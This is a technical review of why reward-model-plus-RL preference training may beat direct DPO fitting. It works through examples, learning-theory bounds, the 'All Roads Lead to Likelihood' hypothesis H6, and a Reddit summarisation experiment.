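Suppose the policy network is too small to give B and C different probabilities, but the reward model can still tell them apart. Without a reference policy, the fitted rewards are still ln 6, ln 2 and 0, and RL finds the best policy available, with probabilities of about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. Direct fitting can only predict that B and C win equally often against each other, so it learns nothing from comparisons between them. It makes A three times as likely as B, which gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The RL policy scores 2.178 on reward plus entropy,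 and the directly fitted policy scores 2.164.

The directly fitted policy also depends on which pairs raters compared. If they compare A with C seven more times and choose A six times, exactly as the reward model predicted, the rewards and the RL policy stay the same, but the directly fitted policy moves to 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a more serious example, in which DPO ends with a lower expected reward than the policy it started from, even with unlimited comparisons. Whether this happens depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The two-stage route would have raised the expected reward with any policy class, if the reward model was accurate.

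If only the reward model can't distinguish B from C, the results are reversed. The two-stage route ends at 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, while direct fitting recovers 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If both networks have this limitation, both routes end at 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, as Theorem 2.2 implies. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can beat both routes when the two networks share a limitation, but that it cannot always close the gap when only the policy class is too small, even with answers sampled in a way designed to help it.

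They interpret *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* as a case of an accurate reward model and a policy class that is too small. The paper instead hypothesizes that the policy takes more data to learn than the reward model, which could be true even if the network could represent the policy perfectly.

Shi and colleagues also construct an example of that kind, in which neither class is too small and the difference comes only from limited data. The true reward depends on k of an answer's d features. A reward learner with a constraint or penalty that favours rewards with few active features has an error of roughly k log d / n after n comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order d / n, because rewriting the reward in terms of the policy hides the fact that few features matter. If five of 1,000 features matter, the difference is nearly thirtyfold, ignoring constants. Ordinary reward-model training has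 no such constraint or penalty, so the result applies to language models only if their training favours simple rewards without one.

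## Why a reward can be simpler than the policy that is optimal for it

Shi and colleagues built their example so that a few features determine the reward. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* supposes that many real tasks resemble it, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. This difference is called the generation-verification gap, where the policy is the generator and the reward model is the verifier. "Difficulty" can mean computing time, circuit size or the number of examples a learner needs. Only the last bears directly on the puzzle, since both methods start from the same preference pairs.

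### Time, circuits and examples

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input. It belongs to NP if some program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is in NP because checking a completed grid means reading each row, column and box once. Nobody knows a fast method for completing every such grid, and none exists if P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe they do.

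A circuit is an arrangement of logic gates that takes inputs of one fixed length. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. A trained network resembles a circuit more than a program, because its weights can store results that took a long time to find.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* connects computing time to sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. If P and NP differ, some problems have small circuits for checking answers but perhaps none for producing them. A smaller, less expressive class of functions is then enough for the verifier, which checks answers, and a standard result called uniform convergence implies that such a class needs fewer examples.

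A problem that no program can solve can still have very small circuits. For example, suppose the answer to a question depends only on the length of the input. For each length, a circuit that always outputs the same bit is enough, even if no program can compute the list of correct bits. Ruling out small circuits for some NP problems takes a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which is that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. The March 2025 text of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* claims that P ≠ NP leaves some generators without a circuit of polynomial depth. The ICLR submission weakens this to "not necessarily", but depth is still the wrong measure, because any yes-or-no function of n bits has a circuit of depth about n + log₂ n if the number of gates can grow exponentially.

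The number of examples a learner needs depends on how many alternatives the data must rule out, not on how complex a circuit the function requires. A learner that already knows the right function is one of two can identify it from a single noiseless example on which the two disagree, even if both need enormous circuits. A table of unrelated entries has a shallow circuit, but a learner has to see an example of every entry.

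The paper raises a version of this objection to its own argument. If reward models and policies can express the same functions, there are as many verifiers to choose from as generators, and uniform convergence gives both the same sample complexity. A simple reward then needs fewer examples only if training finds simple functions more readily than complicated ones, and the paper relies on this simplicity bias.

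### Ng and Russell's argument

The idea that rewards are simpler than policies comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derives three algorithms for finding one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ...". Its own example is driving. A learner uses recordings of human drivers to find how much weight the reward should give each of several features, then learns to drive by ordinary reinforcement learning.

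The March text of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* illustrates the point with a maze. A learner can infer the reward from some routes that reach the goal without passing through a wall, each preferred to anything else. Learning the soft-optimal policy requires data that determine how the directions rank at every cell. If someone moves a wall, the rule "reach the goal without crossing a wall" is still correct, but the best direction may change at many cells.

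Not all of this carries over to language models. A language model can only append tokens, and that never changes, so transferability matters less. Both texts of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* point out that Ng and Russell implicitly assume the class of rewards is much smaller than the class of policies, whereas developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy. The maze argument also treats each cell as a separate thing to learn, but a network shares its weights across cells and might infer the right direction in most of them from examples in a few.

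*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) recounts a similar change in linguistics in the 1990s, when Optimality Theory replaced complicated step-by-step procedures for generating linguistic forms with simpler descriptions of the rewards those procedures seemed designed to obtain. The paper also suggests that one could train a model that scores whole strings and later distil it into one that writes token by token, which is close to the two-stage route.

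### What the policy's logits encode

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) contrasts autoregressive models, such as language models, which produce a sequence one symbol at a time, with energy-based models, which give each complete sequence a positive weight. Exponentiating an explicit reward model's score gives such a weight.

The soft Q-function turns these weights into a policy:

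Q(text so far, next token) = log Σ exp( r(complete answer) )

The sum runs over every complete answer that begins with the text so far followed by that token. The soft-optimal policy picks each token with probability proportional to exp(Q). A language model's logits, the scores it computes for possible next tokens, are therefore its soft Q-values plus a constant that depends only on the text so far.

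Suppose an answer is a string of three bits, and the reward is ln 4 if exactly two of them are ones and zero otherwise. The strings 110, 101 and 011 each have weight 4 and the other five have weight 1, so the weights sum to 17. Four strings begin with 1, and their weights (1, 4, 4 and 1) sum to 10. The policy should therefore start with 1 with probability 10/17. The same calculation gives the rest of the policy:

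| Text so far | Total weight if the next bit is 0 | Total weight if the next bit is 1 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 7 | 10 | 10/17 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5/7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 11 | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |

One rule thus determines seven conditional distributions. For instance, after 11 the policy should write 0 with probability 4/5. If the rule changes to "exactly one 1", all seven change.

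A reward model only has to count the ones in a finished string. Direct fitting has to find seven next-bit distributions whose log probabilities add up correctly along every string. The probability of 110 is 10/17 × 1/2 × 4/5, and that of 011 is 7/17 × 5/7 × 4/5. Both equal 4/17, but their first two factors differ.

The policy in this example can be computed from only the number of bits remaining (m) and the number of ones still needed (j), because the total weight of all ways to finish is 2^m + 3 · C(m, j), where C(m, j) is the number of ways to place j ones among m bits. A network that learned this formula could handle strings of any length without visiting every prefix. The formula is harder to guess than the rule, but not much harder to compute. Listing the conditional distributions therefore exaggerates the difference in complexity between the reward and the policy, since a policy is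 only as complex as the shortest way to compute those distributions.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that DPO in effect learns the Q-function, which differs from the policy only by a logarithm, and so still faces the difficulty of learning the generator. This correctly describes what has to be computed, but the paper's inference that DPO therefore needs more data again depends on simplicity bias.

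### Tasks without a shortcut

For some tasks, nobody knows a counterpart to that formula. Suppose a prompt contains a logical formula, such as "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)". The answer assigns true or false to each variable in turn, and the reward is ln 4 if the assignment makes the formula true and zero otherwise. Computing the reward takes one reading of the formula. Computing the soft-optimal policy's probabilities for A requires counting the satisfying assignments that each value of A leaves open. Here, all eight assignments with A true satisfy the formula, as do three of the eight with A false. Each satisfying assignment has weight 4 and each of the others has weight 1, so the totals are 32 for A true and 17 for A false, and the policy should make A true with probability 32/49, or about 65 per cent. Counting is easy with four variables, but every known method for formulas in general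 takes exponential time in the worst case.

A Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a road network that visits every town exactly once, is also easier to check than to find. Checking a trip through 20 towns takes about 20 look-ups on the map, but whether a first step can lead to a valid trip depends on which of about 10¹⁷ possible orders the roads allow.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this for sequence models in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. They construct a distribution in which the weight of a complete string is quick to compute, but the probability of the next symbol is NP-hard to compute, even approximately. If NP is not contained in P/poly, an autoregressive model can match this distribution only if its number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string. More training data or computation does not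 help. An exponentially large model could match the distribution by storing all the answers in advance.

Measured by circuit size, a reward can be far simpler than its soft-optimal policy, but it can never be much more complex. Lin and colleagues show that an efficient model of whole strings can represent any distribution that an efficient autoregressive model can, because it can run the autoregressive model over the string and multiply the token probabilities.

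The same result shows that, for some problems whose answers a fast program can check, the probabilities of an autoregressive model of modest size cannot be used even to verify an answer. DPO's implicit reward model scores answers with such probabilities, so on these problems it would be poor at judging answers as well as generating them.

Yet the theorem cannot explain why the two-stage route produces better policies. That route also ends with an autoregressive policy, and if no network of practical size can represent the optimal one, RL cannot find it either. The reward's simplicity can explain the advantage only if the network can represent the optimal policy but the policy is hard to learn from preference pairs. Human labels then have to identify only the reward, and RL uses computation instead of more labels to find the policy.

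Worst-case results are also weak evidence about ordinary prompts. Writing a summary of about 50 tokens does not usually involve solving a logical puzzle, and a useful policy need not be exactly optimal. Models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lin and colleagues show that autoregressive models with hidden intermediate steps do not have the limitation, but calculating the probability of a given answer then takes a lot of computation, because it requires summing over every sequence of steps that could have led to that answer.

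### Where the gap narrows

If every answer is a single token, there are no continuations to account for. The soft-optimal policy is then a softmax of the rewards, which exponentiates them and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so its logarithm equals the rewards up to a constant. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* concludes that the reward and the policy should be equally complex in this case, and tests a similar one with two-word summaries.

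A prime factor of a large number is easier to check than to find, even if it is only one token long. But a policy with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could find it by checking every token, so finding it takes at most about 50,000 times as much computation as checking it. Each additional token in the answer multiplies the number of possibilities by 50,000.

The gap also closes when the reward depends on information that neither network receives. Suppose the score of a summary is its overlap with a reference summary that a person wrote, as in the paper's experiment with the ROUGE-L metric. A perfect verifier would have to store the reference summary for every prompt, and anyone with those references could produce perfect summaries by copying them. On a new prompt, the reward model and the policy can both only estimate what the reference contains. If the reward model received the reference as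 an input, like a grader with an answer key, its task would be easy and the gap would be wide. The size of the gap therefore depends on what each network is given as well as on the task.

A strong reference policy raises a different difficulty for the explanation. The paper's analysis of soft Q-functions uses an entropy term and leaves the reference policy out, as if direct fitting had to learn every next-token distribution from the preference pairs. DPO actually starts from a model that already writes fluently, and it only has to learn the correction. Define

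G(text so far) = log of the average of exp( r(complete answer) / β )

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy would finish the text. The correction for a token is then

log( π*(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) ) = G(text so far + token) − G(text so far)

Direct fitting doesn't have to learn language from scratch, but it does have to learn how each token changes a forecast of the final reward.

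In the three-bit example, the correction to the reference policy can be small. Suppose the reference policy produces 110, 101 and 011 with probability 0.3 each, and each of the other five strings with probability 0.02. With β = 1, the probability of starting with 1 only needs to rise from 0.64 to 0.66, and the probability of a 0 after 11 from 0.94 to 0.98. If the reference policy never produced a wrong string, it would already be optimal.

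The forecast can still be harder to learn than the reward. For a finished answer, G is the reward divided by β, so knowing G for every prefix is enough to recover the reward. Computing G from the reward also requires knowing how the reference policy would continue each prefix. How much harder this makes the forecast depends on how early the quality of an answer becomes visible. If raters dislike a rude tone, the opening words often reveal it, and forecasting the score is almost as easy as assigning it. Forecasting is harder when raters care whether the last line of a calculation is correct, because it requires predicting the steps in between.

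Even when a reward is trivial to compute, the policy that is optimal for it can depend on a probability that nobody can compute exactly. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". Recognising such a text only requires checking its last word. Finding the probability under a language model requires a sum over every sequence that ends that way, which is intractable in general. To be exactly optimal, a policy rewarded for ending in "love" would need this probability for every prefix. A policy could also earn the reward by writing normally and steering towards the word in the last sentence. This would move it further from the reference policy than necessary, though in practice the difference might be small.

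A pretrained starting point therefore weakens the argument from soft Q-functions but does not refute it. The reward model benefits too, since it usually starts from the same checkpoint. The relevant comparison is between the difficulty of learning the correction that turns this checkpoint into the policy and the one that turns it into the reward model, and we cannot infer which is harder from the size of the full policy.

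### Whether language models judge better than they write

The ICLR submission reports that a model trained with DPO can improve its own answers. Sampling N answers and choosing the one that the model's implicit reward model scored highest (best-of-N) raised the win rate. The paper likens this to the self-improvement that *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found. A separate explicit reward model was still significantly better at ranking the same answers.

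The self-improvement result is weaker evidence for the paper's explanation than it looks, because the policy and the implicit reward model use the same weights, so neither can have been easier to learn than the other. Selection helps because scoring a finished answer takes much less computing time than searching for a high-scoring one. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) formally describes this asymmetry, in which a model can compute each next-token probability quickly even though finding its most probable complete answer is hard. The explicit reward model's advantage is more relevant, because that model learned from the same preference pairs and ended up better at evaluating answers.

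On some tasks, also, judging should be no easier than answering. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will probably write that date when asked and approve it when someone else writes it, since both depend on the same stored information. Checking would help only if the model could work out the date another way or look it up.

A reward model can also be accurate on typical answers and wrong about unusual ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* acknowledges persistent concerns about over-optimisation, in which training against a reward model exploits its errors. It also suggests that neither reward models nor policies generalise very well beyond their training data.

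## The hypothesis that RL searches only policies optimal for simple rewards

A simple reward saves preference data only if training takes advantage of its simplicity. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes that it does, in a hypothesis numbered H6. The hypothesis has three premises:

1. The reward behind the raters' choices is a simpler function than the policy that is soft-optimal for it.
2. Neural networks need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, so reward training finds a relatively simple reward.
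3. RL returns a policy that is soft-optimal for that reward.

If all three hold, the two-stage route chooses only among policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards. The paper calls the set of simple rewards R_sim and the set of these policies Π(R_sim). Direct fitting chooses from Π, the set of all policies the network can represent, so it needs more preference pairs to rule out the wrong ones.

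Only the requirement that the reward be simple restricts the search. Every policy is soft-optimal for at least one reward, its own log-probability, so requiring a policy to be optimal for some reward excludes nothing. The paper doesn't define how simple the reward must be.

H6 is a claim about limited data. According to the March 2025 text, the advantage would disappear with unlimited data, because enough preference pairs would determine the policy at every prefix and even a perfect reward model would have nothing to add. The text includes no estimate of how many pairs that would take, and in its account the learned reward can become more complicated as the data grow. An advantage that persists at every dataset size tested so far would therefore be compatible with H6.

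The second premise is the simplicity bias. A large network can usually fit its training examples in many ways. Most of these would predict new examples badly, yet training tends to settle on functions that predict new examples well. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* lists several proposed causes. Gradient descent may favour solutions with small weights, and network designs may favour smooth functions. Training may also approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that gives more weight to shorter programs.

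The two texts describe the bias differently. According to the March text, large networks learn shallow circuits "without requiring more samples", which means only that the extra size does no harm. H6 depends on the stronger claim in the ICLR submission, that networks need fewer samples to learn shallow circuits than deep ones.

### Proper and improper learning

In the ICLR submission, H6 is titled "Online PFT is Proper Policy Learning", where PFT stands for preference fine-tuning. In learning theory, a proper learner must return a function from a fixed class that contains the target, the function to be learned. An improper learner may return any function, including one from that class, so improper learning is never harder than proper learning in this standard sense.

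Improper learning can save much computation. Suppose a rule over 20 yes-or-no features accepts any answer that meets at least one of three conditions, such as "short and polite" or "accurate and not repetitive". Finding a rule of this form that fits a set of examples is NP-hard. But any such rule can be rewritten as a list of requirements, each satisfied by any one of three features, and finding a list that fits is fast. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ rules of the first kind and 2^64,000 possible lists, so the faster method searches a far larger set.

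The March text defines improper learning as having to search a larger class when a smaller one contains the target, whereas the term normally means being allowed to. According to a footnote in both texts, searching the larger class usually makes learning computationally easier, but in preference training this may not be worth the extra examples.

On this reading, the two-stage route is a proper learner for the class Π(R_sim), and it needs the computation of RL to stay within that class. Direct fitting is improper because it may return any policy in Π. These terms apply if the best policy belongs to Π(R_sim). If raters' preferences are too complicated for any reward in R_sim to represent, searching only Π(R_sim) excludes the best policy.

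### How many examples a class needs

A standard bound shows how the number of candidates can affect the need for data. Suppose the labels contain no noise, so that some function in a finite class H predicts every choice correctly, and the learner returns any function that fits all its examples. To have an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n = ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

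examples. A function with an error rate above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all n with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such functions, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

With ε and δ both at 0.05, a class of 2^1000 policies needs about 13,900 examples, while a class of 2^20 (roughly a million) simple rewards needs about 340. For the rules over 20 features, the formula gives about 1,400 examples for the proper learner and 890,000 for the improper one.

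These numbers of examples are sufficient but may not be necessary. For example, suppose a class has 2^1000 functions that each divide numbers into low and high at a different cut-off. The formula again gives 13,900, but about 74 examples are enough, because the learner only needs one example close to the true cut-off on each side. A larger class therefore doesn't prove that direct fitting needs more data. Proving that would require a lower bound, which shows that no learner of a given kind can succeed with fewer examples.

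The formula also covers only errors on pairs like those in the dataset. A reward model that ranks 95 per cent of such pairs correctly can still be wrong about the high-scoring answers that RL searches for.

### When the two classes are the same size

If both classes have 2^1000 members, the bound gives 13,900 examples for each, so the advantage disappears. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* concedes this, but notes that such bounds often predict the behaviour of deep networks poorly.

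A different bound, named after Occam's razor, can restore the advantage. Choose a code before seeing the data, and let L(h) be the number of bits it uses to describe the function h. No description may be the beginning of another, which limits how many functions can have short ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all the examples then has an error rate of at most ε, provided that

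n ≥ ( L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

The proof is the same as before, except that each function gets a share 2^(−L(h)) of the permitted failure probability instead of an equal share. A function with a 20-bit description again needs about 340 examples, and one with a 1,000-bit description about 13,900, but now both can belong to the same large class. The learner benefits only if it returns a function that fits the examples and has a short description. Under H6, the simplicity bias leads it to do so.

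The same policy can have a long or a short description. Suppose a policy makes a yes-or-no choice at each of 1,000 prefixes. Listing the choices takes 1,000 bits. If the policy is optimal for one of the 2^20 simple rewards, "optimise reward number 348,112" also describes it. A code with a built-in command for optimising a reward needs 20 bits for the number and one for the command. An ideal learner using that code could learn the policy from about 350 examples, almost as few as it would need to learn the reward.

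H6 therefore holds only if the policy network has no short way to encode the instruction to find the optimal policy for a given reward. This is plausible because a language model computes its next-token probabilities in a fixed number of layers, which leaves little room to work through the possible continuations of a prefix and find what is optimal. Direct fitting has to learn a map from each prefix to the next token. In the two-stage method, the RL algorithm does the optimisation during training, so the preference pairs only have to identify the reward.

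The possible causes of simplicity bias have different consequences for H6, though the paper treats them as interchangeable. Solomonoff induction weighs programs by their length, regardless of how long they take to run. Under it, "optimise this reward" would be nearly as simple as the reward itself, so direct fitting would have no disadvantage. A bias towards shallow circuits favours the reward, because running the optimiser takes many steps. But some tasks have a shortcut, such as the counting formula for strings with exactly two ones, that makes the direct map short too.

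### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Theorem 3.1 of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* connects the restricted search to maximum likelihood. It applies to any set of rewards R_sim, provided the policy network can represent the soft-optimal policy for each reward in the set. If we choose the reward in R_sim that best fits the preference pairs and then solve the RL problem exactly, the resulting policy gives the recorded choices the highest likelihood of any policy in Π(R_sim).

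The proof relies on the fact that a soft-optimal policy predicts the same choices as its reward, because log Z(x) cancels between two answers to the same prompt. The soft-optimal policy for the reward that fits the choices best is therefore the policy in Π(R_sim) that fits them best.

In the earlier example, raters chose A over B in three of four comparisons and B over C in two of three. Suppose R_sim contains only rewards in which the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. The favoured answer won five of the seven comparisons, so the best-fitting gap g satisfies σ(g) = 5/7, which gives g = ln 2.5. The rewards are 2 ln 2.5, ln 2.5 and 0, and RL gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. Direct fitting finds the same policy if it considers only policies that favour A over B by the same ratio as B over C. Without the restriction, both methods give about 0.67,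 0.22 and 0.11. The restricted policy is better if the true gaps are equal and the difference between the two win rates is noise, but it can be worse if the true gaps differ.

The two texts state the assumption differently. The ICLR submission requires the network to represent the soft-optimal policy for every reward in R_sim. The March text requires this only for the best-fitting reward, but also assumes that the implicit reward of the best restricted policy belongs to R_sim. Neither version requires the network to represent policies optimal for complicated rewards, so both are less demanding than the assumption of matching classes.

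The theorem is correct, but it does not depend on the rewards being simple. It holds for any set of rewards R_sim, even the set of rewards that depend only on how often the letter "e" appears, which would produce a useless policy. The theorem also does not prove that ordinary reward training searches only simple rewards. That training searches all of R, and under the assumptions of Theorem 2.2 it leads to the same set of policies as direct fitting. Because the theorem does not involve sample size, it does not show how many fewer preference pairs would be needed if the search were restricted to R_sim.

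The authors know of no other way to restrict the search to Π(R_sim). Fitting the policy directly within that set would mean checking each candidate by finding the soft-optimal policy for a simple reward, so every step of direct fitting would contain an RL problem.

The third premise is also an idealisation. In the paper's experiments, the second stage is online DPO on answers sampled only once, from the starting policy. It uses the same batch size and number of gradient steps as direct fitting, so the policy network sees the same number of pairs. If that is too few pairs to learn a complicated policy from human labels, it is unclear why it should be enough when the labels come from a reward model. The policy might learn more from each new pair, for instance because a single reward model labels them all by the same standard. But that benefit would not come from the smaller search space, and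 H6 does not account for it.

### A proof for sparse rewards

The argument for H6 is incomplete without a proof that, under ordinary training on the same preference pairs, a network needs fewer pairs to learn the reward than an equally large network needs to learn the policy. Shi and colleagues come closest with their sparse-reward construction, which concerns preferences.

In the construction, an answer has two tokens, and the reward is the sum of a score for the first token and a score for the pair. The score for the first token is a weighted sum of d features, with only k nonzero weights. The proof fixes the weights for the second token at their correct values, so each learner only has to find the weights for the first token.

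Learning an explicit reward model requires finding k non-zero weights. The policy's weights must also include the soft value of the first token, which depends on how the reference policy would continue. In the construction, this value makes the sparse weight vector dense, so DPO has to estimate all d weights.

The two methods would need the same amount of data if the reward were a weighted sum of features of the whole answer and the policy were the reference policy multiplied by the exponential of that sum. Both would be estimating the same weights. The difference arises only when the policy must produce the answer token by token. The theorems cover two-token answers, although Shi and colleagues expect the same effect in longer ones.

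The reward learner's advantage depends on how it searches for the sparse weights. The error rate of about k log d / n applies to the best fit with at most k non-zero weights. With k = 5 and d = 1,000, finding that fit by brute force means comparing about eight trillion sets of features. A faster method penalises the total size of the weights, but its error is only guaranteed to be at most about √(k log d / n). The lower bound for DPO, d / n, applies only when n is at least about d², or a million comparisons here. At that point, ignoring constants, the faster method's guaranteed limit is 0.006, while DPO's error is about 0.001. The faster method may do better than its guarantee, but these bounds do not show that it beats DPO.

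Real rewards may also be less sparse than the example. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an effective reward model used 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of the features of a frozen pretrained network. With 1,000 features, that level of sparsity would reduce the advantage in error from a factor of nearly 30 to a factor between 2 and 3.5, again ignoring constants.

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment without a sparsity penalty. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, labelled either for which answer was better or for which was safer. They report that the explicit reward model learned more from small samples than DPO's implicit one with both kinds of label. H6 predicts this pattern for ordinary training, but the result does not identify simplicity as the cause, because any other handicap of implicit reward models could also produce it.

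### Demonstrations and verified answers

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that a small class of rewards can be enough for learning even when the class of possible policies is infinite. Their learner sees one correct answer to each training prompt, with no comparisons or scores. They assume that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a known small class, and treat a whole answer as a single choice. They assume nothing about which correct answers the demonstrator prefers, so even a class of two rules allows infinitely many policies.

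Maximum likelihood can fail badly in this setting. Suppose a prompt has 20 possible answers and there are two candidate rules. The true rule accepts 11 answers and the wrong one accepts 10, with only one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives the common answer. The learner chooses between two policies, each of which spreads its probability evenly over the answers that one rule accepts. The wrong rule's policy gives each demonstration a probability of 1/10, while the true rule's policy gives it only 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the wrong rule's policy, which answers correctly 10 per cent of the time, however many demonstrations there are.

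The successful method keeps a weight for every candidate rule and gives the answer whose supporting rules have the most total weight. After each demonstration, it discards the rules that reject the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of the remaining rules that reject its own answer. The total weight never rises, and each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so with 2^20 candidate rules the method makes at most 20 mistakes. Joshi and colleagues show that with a plain majority vote among the rules that fit the demonstrations, the number of mistakes can be proportional to the number of rules.

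This supports the idea that learning what is correct can take less data than learning how someone answers. But Joshi and colleagues assume a small class of rewards, whereas under H6 that small class has to follow from the way networks learn. Their analysis also offers little support for the two-stage route. Choosing any rule that fits the demonstrations and then optimising for it can fail, because a rule that accepts every answer always fits. Preference data reduce this problem by including rejected answers. The weighted vote is also improper in the standard sense, since its answers to different prompts need not all be correct under any single candidate rule.

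Foster and colleagues (2024) make the case for direct imitation in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Following their approach, Joshi and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is optimal and belongs to a finite class Π, maximum likelihood falls short of the demonstrator's expected reward by at most

6 · ln( 2|Π| / δ ) / m

after m demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, when rewards lie between zero and one. For 2^1000 policies, about 84,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05. Apart from constants, no method can guarantee a better result for policy classes in general.

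The length of the answers does not appear in this bound, so longer answers make imitation harder only if they require a larger class of policies. The ICLR submission predicts that the advantage of the two-stage route will grow on tasks that require long-range planning. This is compatible with the bound, but only if planning makes the policy itself more complex, which length alone does not guarantee.

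The guarantee for imitation is weaker when the demonstrator is not optimal, and the imitating policy's shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/√m. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL Is Suboptimal* (Setlur and colleagues, 2025) examines a related case, in which experts solve the same problem in very different ways. According to the summary in *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a policy trained to imitate n expert solutions falls short by at least about σ/√n, where σ measures how much the solutions vary. A verifier trained on the rewards of such solutions has an expected error of at most about H/n, where H is the solution length.

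The verifier's error shrinks faster as the number of solutions, n, grows, but it also increases with their length, H. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its bound falls below imitation's only once n exceeds (H/σ)². If σ is 1 and solutions have 1,000 steps, that takes a million solutions. The verifier also learns from rewards the imitator never receives, so its advantage could come from that extra information. In the comparison H6 has to explain, both routes learn from the same human labels.

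## Testing the explanation on summarisation

The proofs don't establish whether reward models need fewer preference pairs than policies do, so H6 has to be tested by experiment. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests the hypothesis on summaries of Reddit posts. Swamy and colleagues first check that the two-stage route does better when both routes use the same human labels. They then test rival explanations, and finally try two tasks where H6 predicts the two-stage route will have no advantage.

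### The experimental design

The data are Reddit posts with human-written summaries ("TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read"), plus about 93,000 pairs of summaries that raters compared. The models come from Pythia, a family of open language models, and have 1.4, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues first fine-tune a model for one pass over about 117,000 human-written summaries. Both routes start from this supervised model.

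Direct fitting trains the supervised model with the DPO loss for one pass over the preference pairs. For the two-stage route, Swamy and colleagues turn a copy of the supervised model into a reward model, train it for one pass over the same pairs, and then run online DPO. The policy generates 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranks them, and the top and bottom summaries form a new pair. The model that generated the summaries serves as the reference policy.

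Both routes use the same loss, so the comparison avoids a complication of earlier studies that compared DPO with PPO. The policy also learns only which summary the reward model scored higher, not the scores themselves. According to the paper, this rules out any explanation that depends on how widely the scores vary.

The policy generates all its summaries before it trains on any of them, so the experiments measure the value of one round of samples labelled by a reward model. They do not test PPO or any other policy-gradient method, which is what most people mean by RL in this setting.

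The judge, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, compares the policy's summary of a post with the human-written one and picks the summary that better covers the important points without unimportant details. Each evaluation uses 600 test posts, and the reported win rates cover three training runs with different random seeds.

### The gap in win rates

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters (%) | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters (%) |
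|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the supervised model has the same starting point and number of policy updates as one pass of DPO, and it leads by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger one. Online DPO from the DPO model has had two passes of policy training, so the fair comparison is with two passes of DPO, which it beats by 7.1 points with the smaller model. There is no such comparison for the larger model, where starting from the DPO model gave no further gain.

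A win rate from 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points. If each of the three runs used a separate sample of posts, their average would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between two such averages would have one of about 1.7. The gaps of 6.4 and 5.9 points are more than three times as large as 1.7, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in which posts were sampled. Differences between training runs add some uncertainty.

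The offline baseline is also unlikely to have been badly tuned. According to the March 2025 text, offline DPO was tuned at length and scored much higher than in earlier papers. The online runs reuse the same settings, so any benefit from the tuning should favour the offline runs. However, a second pass of DPO over the human pairs added 2.5 points, so there was still more to learn from them after the first.

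The March text, but not the ICLR submission, also includes a check that does not involve GPT-4o. It scores each policy by adding how badly the policy predicts the raters' recorded choices to how far it has moved from the reference policy, estimated from the policy's own samples. A round of online DPO improved the DPO policy's score, which makes it less likely that the online policies merely exploit GPT-4o's biases. But the improvement could come from either term. If it came from the second, it would support the rival view that direct fitting is worse at staying close to the reference policy.

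### What else differs between the runs

Swamy and colleagues emphasise that only the training data change between offline and online DPO, but the ICLR submission's appendix describes one other difference, in sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its ordinary probabilities. At 0.1, it first multiplies its logits by ten, so a token that was 1.5 times as likely as another becomes about 58 times as likely. The policy samples its 25 summaries at 0.1, and online DPO then applies the same multiplication inside the loss. The appendix describes no such step for offline DPO.

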